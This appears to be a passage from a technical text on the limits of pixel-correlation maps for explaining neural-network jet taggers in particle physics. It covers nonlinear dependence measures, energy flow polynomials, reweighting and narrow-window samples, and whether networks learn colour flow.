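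Critics reply that such interventions test the model on impossible data, an objection that Chen and colleagues trace to earlier work on Shapley values. In the three-pixel example, x₁ and x₂ always differ by exactly 1 in real images, but almost no image has this property once x₂ is set to zero. The accuracy of 69 per cent is therefore measured almost entirely on images that never occur. This matters for judging how the classifier performs on real data, but much less for judging whether its output depends on x₂.

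Chen and colleagues' distinction between explanations that are "true to the model" and those that are "true to the data" is still used, for instance in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). They consider truth to the model the better choice for most applications of explainable AI, but they also note that giving credit to variables the model does not use can be useful. A model may depend indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its designers excluded, through inputs correlated with it, and an explanation that preserves correlations can reveal this.

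For validating taggers, Janzing and colleagues have the stronger case. Suppose a physicist trains the classifier x₁ − x₂ on simulated images, but in real images x₂ records only half the noise. The output becomes z + n/2, and accuracy falls from 100 to 84 per cent. An error in simulating x₃, however large, would not affect the output. Yet a physicist who used the correlation map to decide which pixels to check would start with x₃ and might never check x₂.

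In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) now call measures that consider each feature alone insufficient, because features can carry information together that none of them carries separately. They still disagree with Janzing, holding that an explanation should not credit a feature merely because it cancels noise. Their method needs a diagram of which variables cause which, and drawing one for the hundreds of pixels in a jet image would be a large task.

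## Interactions between pixels and curved responses

The suppressor x₂ was blank on the map because the effect of a correlated pixel cancelled x₂'s own contribution. But a pixel the classifier uses can be blank even if it is uncorrelated with every other pixel. Pearson's coefficient measures only the straight-line trend between one pixel and the output, and the output can depend on a pixel without such a trend.

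### Curved responses

Suppose a pixel holds 0, 1 or 2 GeV, and a classifier returns 1 when the pixel holds 0 or 2 GeV and 0 when it holds 1 GeV. If the three intensities are equally common, the fall in output from 0 to 1 GeV cancels the rise from 1 to 2 GeV, so the correlation between the pixel's intensity and the output is zero, even though moving the pixel from 1 GeV to either of the other values changes the output.

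The zero also depends on the sample. If half the images hold 2 GeV and a quarter hold each of the other values, the correlation is 0.17. If half the images are dark instead, it is −0.17. A smooth version of the example shows why. If the output is (x − μ)², where μ is the pixel's average, then

Cov(x, c) = E[(x − μ)³]

The right-hand side measures how lopsided the pixel's distribution is. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long tail of high values, as jet pixels typically have. A U-shaped response would therefore often appear on a jet map as a red pixel, which a reader could not distinguish from a steady increase.

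### Exactly one of two pixels

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent pixels, each lit (1) with probability p and otherwise dark (0). A classifier returns 1 when exactly one of them is lit:

c = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The average output is 2p(1 − p). When x₁ is lit, the output is 1 only if x₂ is dark, so E[x₁c] = p(1 − p). Therefore

Cov(x₁, c) = p(1 − p) − p × 2p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

The factor p(1 − p) is the pixel's variance, and 1 − 2p is the average effect of lighting it. Lighting x₁ raises the output by 1 if x₂ is dark and lowers it by 1 if x₂ is lit. At p = 0.5 these effects are equally common and cancel. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation, which is the same for both pixels:

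r = (1 − 2p) / √(2 − 4p(1 − p))

Both correlations are 0 at p = 0.5, 0.37 at p = 0.3 and −0.37 at p = 0.7. The classifier is the same in all three samples, and changing either pixel always flips its output. Only the share of lit pixels differs. An analyst who compared the maps for p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 could easily conclude that they came from opposite classifiers.

The covariance is zero at p = 1/2 even if the pixels are correlated. If each pixel is lit in a share p of images and a is the share in which only x₁ is lit, the covariance is a(1 − 2p). Correlation between the pixels changes a, so it changes the strength of the colour but not its sign.

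If the true label is also 1 when exactly one pixel is lit, the classifier is always right. At p = 0.5, its map, the label map and the error map are all blank at both pixels. A classifier that returns 1 when the pixels match is always wrong, and its map is blank too. Logistic regression, which cannot use the product x₁x₂, gives both pixels a weight of zero and returns 0.5 for every image.

Jet pixels are empty most of the time, so an exact cancellation is unlikely. At p = 0.1, both correlations are 0.62. A classifier that returns 1 when at least one pixel is lit has correlations of 0.69, so its map looks nearly the same. The two classifiers disagree only when both pixels are lit, which happens in 1 per cent of images. In sparse images, the map shows that the pixels are associated with the output but not how they combine.

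Many interactions also show up in the correlations of individual variables. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions* (Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma, 2013) illustrates joint effects with a cup of coffee, which neither sugar nor stirring sweetens alone. If people add sugar half the time and stir half the time, independently, each action has a correlation of 0.58 with sweetness. A map would colour both but would not show that each has an effect only when combined with the other.

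### Shapes that move

A classifier may also respond to a shape that can appear anywhere in the image. Suppose ten pixels form a circle and every image has two lit pixels, which are neighbours only in signal images. If all positions are equally likely, each pixel is lit in 20 per cent of the images of both classes, so the map of a perfect classifier is blank.

A simpler shape produces nonzero correlations, but they are often too weak to detect. Suppose every signal image has one bright pixel, equally likely to be any of the 1,600 pixels in a 40 by 40 image, and background images have none. If half the images are signal and half are background, each pixel's correlation with a perfect classifier's output is 0.018, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.029 for 20,000 images.

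Convolutional networks are well suited to such patterns because they apply the same filters across the whole image, and their pooling layers keep only the largest response in each small block. De Oliveira and colleagues found circular features in many first-layer filters of their W tagger, and related them to the subjets and the distances between them. Alignment fixes the direction of the second subjet from the first, but the distance still varies from jet to jet, as do the positions of any fainter radiation.

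### What the physicists said about these limits

De Oliveira and colleagues show in a footnote that two variables can matter together when neither matters alone. They take two independent random signs, X₁ and X₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Y be their product. Each sign alone is independent of Y, but together they determine it. This is the two-pixel example at p = 0.5 in different notation, because the product is −1 when exactly one sign is positive.

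The footnote is about physics variables, not pixels. It qualifies the team's conclusion that the networks had fully learned N-subjettiness and the distance between the subjets, because a variable that adds nothing by itself may still add something in combination with another.

De Oliveira and colleagues wrote that a pixel-discriminant correlation map "only represents linear correlations with the network output", and suggested in the same sentence that it gives a sense of where the network is looking for discriminating features. It does so only if those features correlate linearly with the output. The balanced two-pixel classifier depends only on two pixels, yet its map is blank at both. *Identifying the Quantum Properties of Hadronic Resonances using Machine Learning* warns about correlations that depend on several pixels, and this is such a case.

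### Jet mass

Jet mass is the most important physical example, because it is a sum over pairs of pixels. If each pixel counts as a massless particle with energy E_i, and θ_ij is the angle between pixels i and j, then

m² = 2 Σ_{i<j} E_i E_j (1 − cos θ_ij)

(De Oliveira and colleagues print the formula without the 2, but their two-particle example with a mass of √2 requires it.) For a narrow jet, this is close to

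m² ≈ Σ_{i<j} p_i p_j d_ij²

where p_i is the transverse momentum in pixel i and d_ij is the distance between the pixels in the detector's angular units. Two subjets of 125 GeV each at a distance of 0.64 have a mass of 80 GeV. So do subjets of 200 and 50 GeV at a distance of 0.8. No single pixel has to have a particular brightness for a jet to have the mass of a W boson.

A single-pixel map can still pick up part of the mass. If r_i is the position of pixel i relative to the image's centre and P is the total transverse momentum, the sum over pairs splits into two terms:

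Σ_{i<j} p_i p_j |r_i − r_j|² = P Σ p_i |r_i|² − |Σ p_i r_i|²

When P is nearly the same for every jet, the term P Σ p_i |r_i|² is a weighted sum of pixels, with larger weights further from the centre. A correlation map can reflect this term. The subtracted term contains products of different pixels. For two subjets of 125 GeV at a distance of 0.64, with one at the centre, the subtracted term is 6,400 GeV², half the weighted sum of 12,800 GeV².

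The ideal response to mass is probably curved as well. W jets cluster around 80 GeV, the middle of the 65 to 95 GeV window used for the W taggers. A tagger that used the mass well would tend to give high outputs there and lower ones at both ends of the window. Even if an analyst added each jet's mass to the map as an extra pixel, its correlation with the output could be close to zero.

De Oliveira and colleagues' test of adding the mass to each network's output avoids this problem. They binned jets by both output and mass, then used the ratio of signal to background in each bin as a new classifier. This ratio can rise and fall with mass, so the test does not assume a straight-line relation.

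The improvement they found shows that the networks had missed some of the information in the mass, but it doesn't show whether they used the rest. To investigate further, the team plotted the distribution of each variable at every value of the output. N-subjettiness and the distance between subjets had strong nonlinear relationships with the output, and the mass had a much weaker one. These plots can reveal curved relationships that Pearson's coefficient misses, but they show only that a variable is associated with the output, not that the networks rely on it.

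### Measures that detect curves

Spearman's rank correlation detects curved relations that always rise or always fall. If the output is a strictly increasing function of a pixel's intensity, it is 1 however sharply the function bends. But it is zero for the balanced U-shape. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, and *Coverage correlation* (2025) point out that the classical coefficients, including Spearman's, are poor at detecting relations that change direction, even in data without noise.

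Chatterjee's own coefficient is 0 only if the two variables are independent, and 1 only if one is an exact function of the other. To compute it for a pixel, an analyst sorts the images by the pixel's intensity and measures how much the output's rank jumps from one image to the next. Small jumps mean the intensity largely determines the output, whatever the shape of the curve.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For the balanced U-shape, it is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty in the output, because the pixel determines the output.

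Distance correlation, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) introduced in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, compares images in pairs. For every pair of images k and l, let a_kl be the difference in the pixel's intensity and b_kl the difference in the output, both without signs. From each a_kl, the analyst subtracts the averages of its row and column and adds the overall average, which gives A_kl. The same steps turn b_kl into B_kl. The squared distance covariance of n images is then

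V² = (1/n²) Σ A_kl B_kl

The squared distance correlation is V² divided by the square root of the product of V² for the pixel with itself and V² for the output with itself. In the population, it is zero only if the pixel and the output are independent. *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010) shows patterns of points for which the Pearson correlation is essentially zero but the distance correlation detects the dependence.

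The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) works in a similar way. It uses functions called kernels to score how similar two images are, first in their values at the pixel and then in their outputs, and measures whether images with similar pixel values also tend to have similar outputs. With suitable kernels, it is also zero only when the pixel and the output are independent. Sejdinovic and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of distance covariance.

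The table applies these measures to the balanced U-shape and to the two-pixel classifier at p = 0.5.

| Measure | U-shape | One pixel of the pair | Both pixels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0 | 0 | – |
| Spearman | 0 | 0 | – |
| Mutual information | 0.92 bits | 0 | 1 bit |
| Distance correlation | 0.56 | 0 | 0.53 |
| HSIC | above 0 | 0 | above 0 |

Any measure of association between the output and one pixel of the pair must be zero, because the two are independent. The output is 1 in half of the images in which x₁ is lit and in half of those in which it is dark. Only a measure that takes both pixels at once can detect the relation.

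These measures are a useful supplement to a Pearson map for finding curved responses. A pixel with a Pearson correlation near zero but a clearly positive distance correlation may have a curved response. However, the measures have no sign, so a map of them cannot show whether a brighter pixel goes with a higher or a lower output. They also take more computation. Calculating a distance correlation directly for 20,000 images requires comparing about 200 million pairs of images for every pixel.

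### Correlating pairs of pixels

To detect the two-pixel interaction, an analyst can correlate the output with a product of pixels. It is best to subtract each pixel's average first, because the raw product x₁x₂ also rises and falls with x₁ and x₂ separately. The centred product is

u = (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

and the classifier's output, measured from its own average, is exactly

c − c̄ = (1 − 2p)(x₁ − p) + (1 − 2p)(x₂ − p) − 2u

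When the pixels are independent, the three terms on the right are uncorrelated with one another, so their squared correlations with the output add up to 1. The table shows each term's share of the output's variance.

| Share of images in which each pixel is lit | r for each pixel | r for the centred product | Share of variance from the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | −0.47 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | −0.85 | 72% |
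| 0.5 | 0 | −1.00 | 100% |
| 0.7 | −0.37 | −0.85 | 72% |
| 0.9 | −0.62 | −0.47 | 22% |

The product's correlation is negative in every sample, because its multiplier is always −2. Its strength still depends on the sample.

Testing products of pixels is difficult because there are so many pairs. An image of 25 by 25 pixels has 625 pixels and 195,000 pairs, and one of 40 by 40 has almost 1.3 million pairs. Sejdinovic and colleagues warn that every extra product term requires another test and so raises the risk of a false positive. With 20,000 images, the Bonferroni-corrected threshold for a significant correlation is 0.028 for single pixels and 0.036 for pairs.

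That increase is modest, but sparse images make the estimates unreliable. Two independent pixels that are each active in 5 per cent of images are active together in only 0.25 per cent, or 50 images out of 20,000, so a few unusual jets can determine the result. A product can also correlate with the classifier's output because it correlates with other products, as happens with single pixels, so a strong coefficient does not prove that the classifier uses that pair. There is no natural way to draw 195,000 coefficients as one picture. An analyst can choose one pixel and map its products with all the others, but covering the whole image takes 625 such maps.

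Dividing the image into blocks reduces the number of pairs. With blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, a 25 by 25 image has only 25 blocks and 300 pairs of blocks, but any interaction between pixels within a block is lost.

In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) use blocks in this way to explain a network's output for a single photograph. They divide the photograph into 49 patches and apply many random masks, blacking out each patch with a probability of one half. They use HSIC to measure the dependence between each patch's presence and the output. Because the masks alter the image, the scores describe the network's response to changes, not an association across a sample.

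When the probability is one half, a response that requires exactly one of two patches gives each patch a score of zero. Novello and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a function of three inputs, A, B and C, each between 0 and 2. The function is 1 if A is below 1 and exactly one of B and C is above 1. In 10,000 random samples, HSIC was 0.018 for A, less than 0.00001 for B and C each alone, and 0.0029 for B and C together.

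A high joint score is not a reliable sign of interaction. A and B together scored 0.0136, more than B and C did, although all of that came from A. Subtracting the separate scores from the joint score isolates the interaction if the kernel allows the scores to be separated properly. One common kernel does not, and it gave −0.004 for A and B, which is meaningless for a measure that cannot be negative. With a kernel that does, the interaction was almost zero for A and B and 0.0008 for B and C.

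In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between patches covering the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single patch, over the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. A map of single patches would have missed the strongest effect. But Novello and colleagues chose such pictures as illustrations and note that not all images have significant interactions, so the example does not show how common such interactions are.

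### Sums over pairs and larger groups

An analyst can also add up the products of all pairs of pixels that are the same distance apart. In the circle of ten pixels, the sum of the products of neighbouring pixels is 1 for every signal image and 0 for every background image, so it correlates perfectly with the output of a perfect classifier. Each neighbouring pair alone has a correlation of only 0.23. Summing over positions solves the problem of the moving shape and also greatly reduces the number of coefficients.

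Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2017), in *Energy flow polynomials*, developed a systematic set of such sums for jets. Each polynomial adds up products over all groups of N particles:

EFP = Σ … Σ z_{i₁} … z_{i_N} × (a product of distances θ between particles in the group)

Here z_i is particle i's share of the jet's energy. Each polynomial can be drawn as a small graph, with a dot for every particle in the group and a line for every distance in the product. *Energy Flow in Particle Collisions* (2020) also explains that, with a suitable definition of distance, the jet's squared mass divided by its squared energy is exactly a polynomial with two dots. A triangle of three dots gives a polynomial that is zero for a jet with only two point-like concentrations of energy. Correlating DeepTop's output with this polynomial would show how the output relates to the third subjet more directly than any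 single-pixel map could, but it would still measure only association.

There are 1,000 polynomials with up to seven lines. Komiske and colleagues found that linear classifiers using the polynomials performed comparably to convolutional networks on jet images. A linear method can therefore capture much of what a deep network does if its inputs already contain the products.

Physicists have used these polynomials to describe trained networks. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) started with a convolutional W tagger that performed better than six standard jet variables combined. They looked for polynomials that rank jets as the network does, scoring each by the share of signal-background pairs in which it and the network agree on which jet ranks higher. They rejected linear correlation because stretching a classifier's output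 changes the correlation but not the ranking. Adding a single polynomial to the six variables closed the performance gap with the network.

Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022), in *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, used distance correlation for a similar search among more than 7,000 polynomials. Kasieczka and Shih (2020) had introduced the measure to jet tagging in *DisCo Fever*, using it during training to keep a tagger's output from depending on a chosen variable. Das and colleagues started with the jet's mass, its transverse momentum and the mass of a possible W boson inside it, then added the polynomial that gave the set the strongest distance correlation with a reference output. They repeated this step, each time using only jets that were hard to classify with the current set. With nine polynomials, a small network that kept 30 per cent of top jets let through about one background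 jet in 1,250, compared with one in 844 for a network given all the polynomials.

Both searches add one variable at a time, so they can still miss a balanced interaction. If two polynomials matter only in combination, neither improves the score on its own. Das and colleagues' method can find one once the other is in the set, because it scores each candidate together with the variables already chosen.

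The results are also stronger evidence about the data than about a network. Das and colleagues ran their search twice, once using the output of LorentzNet, a top-quark tagger, as the reference and once using the true labels. The variables selected in the two searches performed about equally well. They are enough to build a good tagger, but LorentzNet rejects background considerably better, letting through about one background jet in 2,200, so it must use information that the selected variables lack.

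## Maps computed within narrow or reweighted samples

Mass and two-prong structure separate W jets from background so well that they can dominate a map and hide whatever else a network has learned. An analyst can remove a known difference between the classes from the sample and recompute the map, in the hope that the remaining correlations reflect something other than the removed variable.

### Associations within and between groups

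A pooled map, computed from all images together, mixes two kinds of association. Suppose a variable Z divides the images into groups, such as the two classes or narrow ranges of jet mass. By the law of total covariance, a pixel x and the output c satisfy

Cov(x, c) = E[Cov(x, c | Z)] + Cov(E[x | Z], E[c | Z])

The first term is the average covariance within the groups. The second is the covariance between the groups' average pixel intensities and their average outputs.

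The two terms can have opposite signs, as in these four images:

| Class | Pixel (GeV) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 0.3 |
| Background | 3 | 0.1 |
| Signal | 5 | 0.9 |
| Signal | 7 | 0.7 |

Within each class, the brighter image has the lower output, so the correlation is −1 and the covariance is −0.1. But signal images are brighter on average (6 GeV versus 2 GeV) and have higher average outputs (0.8 versus 0.2), which adds a between-class covariance of 0.6. The pooled covariance is therefore 0.5, and the correlation is 0.71. The pixel is red on the pooled map but blue on a map of either class alone.

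Such a reversal also shows that the classifier's map is more than a scaled label map. The between-class term equals (c_S − c_B) Cov(x, y), where c_S and c_B are the average outputs for signal and background and y is the label. If Cov(x, c) = Cov(x, y), as it does for an exact probability, the within-class term must be

E[Cov(x, c | y)] = (1 − c_S + c_B) Cov(x, y)

The factor in brackets cannot be negative, so the average within-class covariance can't have the opposite sign to the pooled covariance. In the table, Cov(x, y) is 1 and Cov(x, c) is 0.5. Separate maps for signal and background would show a reversal, but de Oliveira and colleagues combined the classes in all their maps.

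### Windows and weights

There are two ways to remove a variable such as mass. A narrow window keeps only jets with nearly the same mass, so the between-mass term almost disappears. Weights keep jets of every mass but change how much each one counts. Kasieczka and Shih describe the usual recipe, known as planing. For each class C, the analyst sorts the events into bins of the variable and gives every event in bin j the weight

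w = A_C / n_j

where n_j is the number of events in the bin and A_C is a constant for the class. Every bin then has the same total weight, so the variable has the same flat distribution in both classes.

Planing is also useful in searches for new particles. Physicists look for a bump in a smooth distribution of background masses, and a tagger that selects jets near one mass more often can create a false bump. Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues found in *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) that planing worked about as well as more elaborate remedies, such as training against a second network that is trained to predict the mass, and took less computation. The weights are used only during training in this case, but a reweighted map also needs them in the averages of the correlation formula.

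Weights remove less from a map than a window does. After weighting, both classes have the same mass distribution, so the between-mass term of the label map is zero, but the network's output may still vary with mass. Suppose a pixel averages 2 GeV in jets with a mass of 70 GeV and 4 GeV in jets with a mass of 90 GeV, in both classes, and a network returns 0.3 for the lighter jets and 0.6 for the heavier ones. If each mass has half the weight, the pixel's covariance with the output is 1 × 0.15 = 0.15, although its covariance with the label is zero. The pixel therefore has a colour because of mass, which the weights were meant to remove.

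Kagan notes that matching the classes' mass distributions before training does not guarantee a tagger that ignores mass either. CMS did this for a second version of ImageTop by discarding background jets until their mass distribution matched that of the top jets, and it worked well enough in that case. But a variable that is uninformative by itself can still help a network interpret another one, as in the balanced two-pixel example. Mass can help it interpret the distance between two subjets, for instance, because the expected distance depends on the jet's mass.

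### Weighting away mass, momentum and τ₂₁

De Oliveira and colleagues wanted to remove three variables at once: mass, transverse momentum and τ₂₁, a measure of two-prong structure built from N-subjettiness. To compute N-subjettiness, a program places N axes in the jet and measures how far the energy lies from the nearest one:

τ_N = (1/P) Σ p_i min(d_1i, …, d_Ni)

Here p_i is the transverse momentum of particle i, d_ki is its distance from axis k, and P is the jet's transverse momentum. The ratio τ₂₁ = τ₂/τ₁ is low if two axes describe the jet much better than one does.

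For example, suppose a jet has 150 GeV at its centre, 80 GeV at a distance of 0.6 and 20 GeV halfway between them. With one axis at the centre, τ₁ = (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.3) / 250 = 0.216. If a second axis is placed on the 80 GeV concentration, only the 20 GeV is away from an axis, so τ₂ = 0.024 and τ₂₁ = 0.11. In ordinary jets, the radiation is more spread out and the ratio tends to be higher. In Bradshaw and colleagues' simulations, τ₂₁ alone correctly ordered 75 per cent of random pairs of a two-pronged jet and an ordinary jet, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

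De Oliveira and colleagues sorted the jets into bins of mass and τ₂₁ and weighted each jet by the inverse of its bin's content, in addition to the weights that already matched transverse momentum. They kept the mass range of 65 to 95 GeV and restricted τ₂₁ to between 0.2 and 0.8. With these weights, classifying jets by mass and τ₂₁ was no better than guessing.

The networks trained without the new weights performed much worse than before but still clearly better than guessing, so they had learned something beyond the three variables. A network trained with the weights did considerably better, which the team attributed to its not having to learn τ₂₁. Another reason may be that the other networks' outputs still varied with mass and τ₂₁, which only added noise in the weighted sample.

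De Oliveira and colleagues computed weighted maps for two networks, one trained without the weights and one with them. The maps were similar, but the region to the right of the subjets had stronger colours for the second network. They took this as a sign that radiation around the subjets contributed to what the network had learned beyond the standard variables. Because of the flip during alignment, the right side has no physical meaning of its own. The stronger colours also do not prove that the second network responds more to this region. If the network's output varies less with mass and τ₂₁, the output's standard deviation may be smaller, which would raise its correlations with everything else.

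Planing can also leave a small effective sample size, because jets in sparsely filled bins get large weights. The weighted sample is a mixture of jets that no collider produces. De Oliveira and colleagues called it "a non-physical phase space" and used narrow windows to check whether the networks' advantage persisted in a more natural sample.

### Three narrow windows

For the second experiment, the team kept only jets with a mass of 79 to 81 GeV. For the images and maps, the transverse momentum was 250 to 260 GeV. There were three separate windows of τ₂₁:

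| τ₂₁ | Typical jet |
|---|---|
| 0.19 to 0.21 | two clear prongs |
| 0.39 to 0.41 | intermediate, about equally likely in either class |
| 0.59 to 0.61 | mostly one prong |

The networks had been trained on the general sample, without the mass and τ₂₁ weights. In the most two-pronged window, with the momentum range narrowed further to 250 to 255 GeV, mass and τ₂₁ were hardly better than guessing at separating the classes, but the networks could still separate them.

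In all three windows, the average W jet looked very much like the average background jet, so the team subtracted one from the other. In the most two-pronged window, the difference image had a blue patch at the bottom, where background jets had more energy, and a red patch just above it. A diffuse red region extended from there towards the centre. A blue dot lay just left of the centre, with a red shell on its right.

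De Oliveira and colleagues attributed the two lowest patches to the position of the second subjet, which is slightly further out in background jets. They thought the diffuse red region was probably a sign of colour flow, the way colour charge connects the quarks and gluons in a collision. They gave the same explanation for the red and blue areas in the networks' correlation maps, since W jets should have more radiation between the subjets and background jets should have more around and outside them.

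### Colour flow and the jet pull angle

A W boson is a colour singlet, meaning it has no colour charge, so the two quarks from its decay have matching colours and are connected to each other. A gluon belongs to a colour octet and carries colour charge, so the particles it produces are also connected to other parts of the collision. Radiation tends to fall between connected particles.

*Seeing in Color* (Gallicchio and Schwartz, 2010) isolated this effect in a simulation. It fixed the momenta of two bottom quarks and simulated the radiation from this configuration 3 million times. Each jet's radiation was skewed towards the other jet when the quarks were connected to each other, and towards the beams when they were connected to the beams. Because the quarks' momenta were the same in both cases, the difference had to come from the colour connections. A narrow window gives much weaker control,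 since it fixes only three properties of the finished jet.

To measure the effect in a single event, Gallicchio and Schwartz defined the pull vector of a jet:

t = Σ p_i |r_i| r_i / P

Here r_i points from the jet's axis to particle i, so t points towards the side where the jet has more energy, and particles farther from the axis count for more. The pull angle is the angle between t and the line to the other jet. *Measurement of colour flow using jet-pull observables in tt̄ events* (2018), from the ATLAS experiment, explains that the angle should tend towards zero for connected jets and be spread evenly for unconnected ones.

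The effect also appears in real collisions. An earlier ATLAS analysis, *Measurement of colour flow with the jet pull angle in tt̄ events* (2015), measured the pull angle for jets from W decays. The data agreed with a colour-singlet W boson and disfavoured a simulated colour-octet version by more than three standard deviations.

De Oliveira and colleagues applied the pull angle to the two subjets within each jet. It separated the classes in both the weighted sample and the most two-pronged window, but less well than the networks did. In the weighted sample, the gap was especially large for the network trained with the weights. The team concluded that colour flow could explain a significant part of the networks' performance there, but that they must also have learned something the pull angle does not capture.

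### Did the networks learn colour flow?

The pull-angle comparison shows that information about colour flow remained in the samples after the other variables had been controlled, and roughly how useful it was. The maps can't show this, but they do have a pattern that colour flow is known to produce. *A Guide to Diagnosing Colored Resonances at Hadron Colliders* (2023) subtracted average images of simulated colour-octet particles from those of a colour-singlet particle. The singlet's radiation fell mostly between the two jets from its decay.

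Neither result shows that the networks used colour flow. Faucett and colleagues point out that two classifiers can perform equally well while using different parts of the input and disagreeing about individual jets. The networks could therefore match part of the pull angle's performance without using the same information. De Oliveira and colleagues had combined mass with the networks' outputs, but for the pull angle they only compared performance curves.

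It is also unclear why the networks outperform the pull angle. They could be using other information, or aspects of colour flow that one angle per subjet leaves out. *Theory Predictions for the Pull Angle* (2019) notes that the angle is sensitive to colour flow but lacks infrared and collinear safety, so very soft particles or the splitting of one particle into two can change it. For instance, when a subjet's pull vector is close to zero, a tiny amount of extra energy can turn it in a new direction.

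A more serious rival explanation is the difference between quarks and gluons. The subjets of a W jet come from quarks, whereas de Oliveira and colleagues' background consisted largely of gluon jets, which radiate more. This difference could produce the extra radiation around the subjets of background jets even if the colour connections contributed nothing.

*Identifying the Quantum Properties of Hadronic Resonances using Machine Learning* allows a comparison of the two effects. Filipek, Hsu and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of simulated particles, using weights to remove differences in mass. The table shows how often each method correctly ordered a random pair of jets, one of each kind.

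| Particles compared | Main difference | Network | Pull angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlet and octet, both decaying to quarks | colour | 67% | 54% |
| Singlet and octet, both decaying to gluons | colour | 64% | 54% |
| Two singlets, one decaying to quarks and one to gluons | quarks or gluons, and spin | 89% | 53% |

With the other properties equal, the networks could detect differences in colour, but they detected the quark-gluon difference much more easily. Spin accounts for only part of the third result, since two singlets that both decayed to quarks but differed in spin gave 72 per cent. The percentages do not carry over directly to the earlier study, which used W jets and ordinary jets within a narrow range of τ₂₁. Even so, they make it risky to attribute the remaining colours on the W maps mainly to colour flow.

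Another of their results is hard to reconcile with a simple colour-flow explanation. They expected removing soft radiation to erase some of the colour information, but the network distinguished the singlet from the octet better afterwards. They also warn that simulations may not model colour flow well. The network's performance varied less across the simulation settings they tried, including different colour models, than across tagging methods. Among those settings, varying the strength of the radiation by about 10 per cent had the largest effect.

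The W tagger that Faucett and colleagues studied further supports the quark-gluon explanation. Six standard variables ordered 95.04 per cent of pairs correctly, and the network ordered 95.31 per cent. Adding only the number of active pixels, which approximates the number of particles in the jet, raised the six variables' score to 95.25 per cent. This count is a weak W classifier by itself, but it is well known for separating quark jets from gluon jets. Faucett and colleagues suggest that a tagger can improve by describing either the W signal or the quark and gluon background better.

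A direct test would use simulated events in which the W boson is a colour octet, like those ATLAS used for its comparison. If a network's output fell for jets from these W bosons while the momenta of the two quarks stayed the same, the network would depend on colour flow.

### Differences that the selection leaves in

Windows and weights control only for the variables the analyst chooses. In the most two-pronged window, the second subjet was still slightly further from the centre in background jets than in W jets, even though mass, momentum and τ₂₁ were almost fixed. A network could use this distance, or how the energy is divided between the subjets, to distinguish the jets without using colour flow.

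As in the general sample, a network's map can match the difference between the average images regardless of how the network works, because an output that is an exact probability stays exact in any window defined by the pixels. Interpreting both the map and the difference image as colour flow would then count the same evidence twice.

### Correlations that the selection creates

Selecting images can also add colours to the map. Jet mass, momentum and τ₂₁ are approximately functions of the pixels, so when they are fixed, a change in one pixel has to be offset by changes in others. If an analyst keeps only images in which two independent pixels add up to 100 GeV, the correlation between those pixels changes from 0 to −1. If a classifier returns the value of the first pixel, its correlation with the second also changes from 0 to −1, even though the classifier doesn't use the second pixel.

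The effect is weaker when many pixels share the total. If D pixels are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution, they all have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their fixed sum is zero, so

0 = Dσ² + D(D − 1)ρσ²

and therefore ρ = −1/(D − 1). This is −0.1 for 11 pixels but only −0.0016 for the 625 pixels of a W image, too weak to produce a visible colour.

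Jet pixels are far from exchangeable, however, because a few near the subjets hold most of the energy. A more general result applies to them. If the total intensity P is the same in every image, then for any classifier

Σ_j Cov(x_j, c) = Cov(P, c) = 0

A map with a red region must therefore have a blue region too, although the correlations need not add up to zero, because each is divided by a different standard deviation. In real jet images the total is only roughly constant, so the cancellation is approximate.

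This suggests another source for the weak negative correlations across most of the general W map, which de Oliveira and colleagues attributed to extra radiation in background jets. When the second subjet is brighter, less energy is left for the other pixels, which may account for some of the pale blue. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the team did not test it. In the narrow windows, where the total varies even less, the red between the subjets and the blue outside them may likewise reflect the same effect, so the blue is not independent support for colour flow.

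Fixing the mass also ties the second subjet's energy to its distance from the centre. In the earlier example of two jets, each with a mass of 80 GeV, the 125 GeV subjet was about one and a half pixels closer to the centre than the 50 GeV one. If a network responded only to the second subjet's energy, its map would still tend to be red at the nearer position and blue at the further one, so the map could not show whether the network responded to energy or to distance.

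An analyst can estimate how much colour the selection creates by computing the same kind of map for a simple function, such as the energy of the second subjet, in the same window. Where this map resembles the network's, the selection and that function may be enough to explain the colours.

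## Checking a map by changing the images, and how other methods compare

Every map so far came from unaltered images, even when an analyst had selected or reweighted those images. To find out whether a classifier relies on a pixel, the analyst has to alter that pixel, rerun the classifier and see whether the output changes.

### Erasing a watermark

Suppose every signal image in a sample carries the same watermark in one corner and no background image does. One classifier detects only the object, another detects only the watermark, and a third returns 1 if it detects either. On this sample, all three return 1 for every signal image and 0 for every background image. Their correlation maps are therefore identical, with a correlation of 1 at the watermark, and no other calculation on the unaltered images can distinguish them either.

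Two edits can:

| What the classifier uses | Output for a signal image with the watermark erased | Output for a background image with the watermark added |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 1 | 0 |
| Watermark only | 0 | 1 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 |

Erasing the watermark reveals its influence on the classifier that relies only on it, but not on the one that accepts either the watermark or the object, because the object is still in the picture. Adding the watermark to background images reveals its influence on both classifiers.

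The map also marks the watermark when its association with the signal class is weaker. If the watermark appears on 60 per cent of signal images and 10 per cent of background images, and the two classes are equally common, the output of a perfect classifier that ignores the watermark still has a correlation of 0.52 with the watermark's pixels.

Occlusion applies the same idea to a whole image. The analyst covers one region at a time, often with a grey patch, and records

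m = c(x) − c(x with the region covered)

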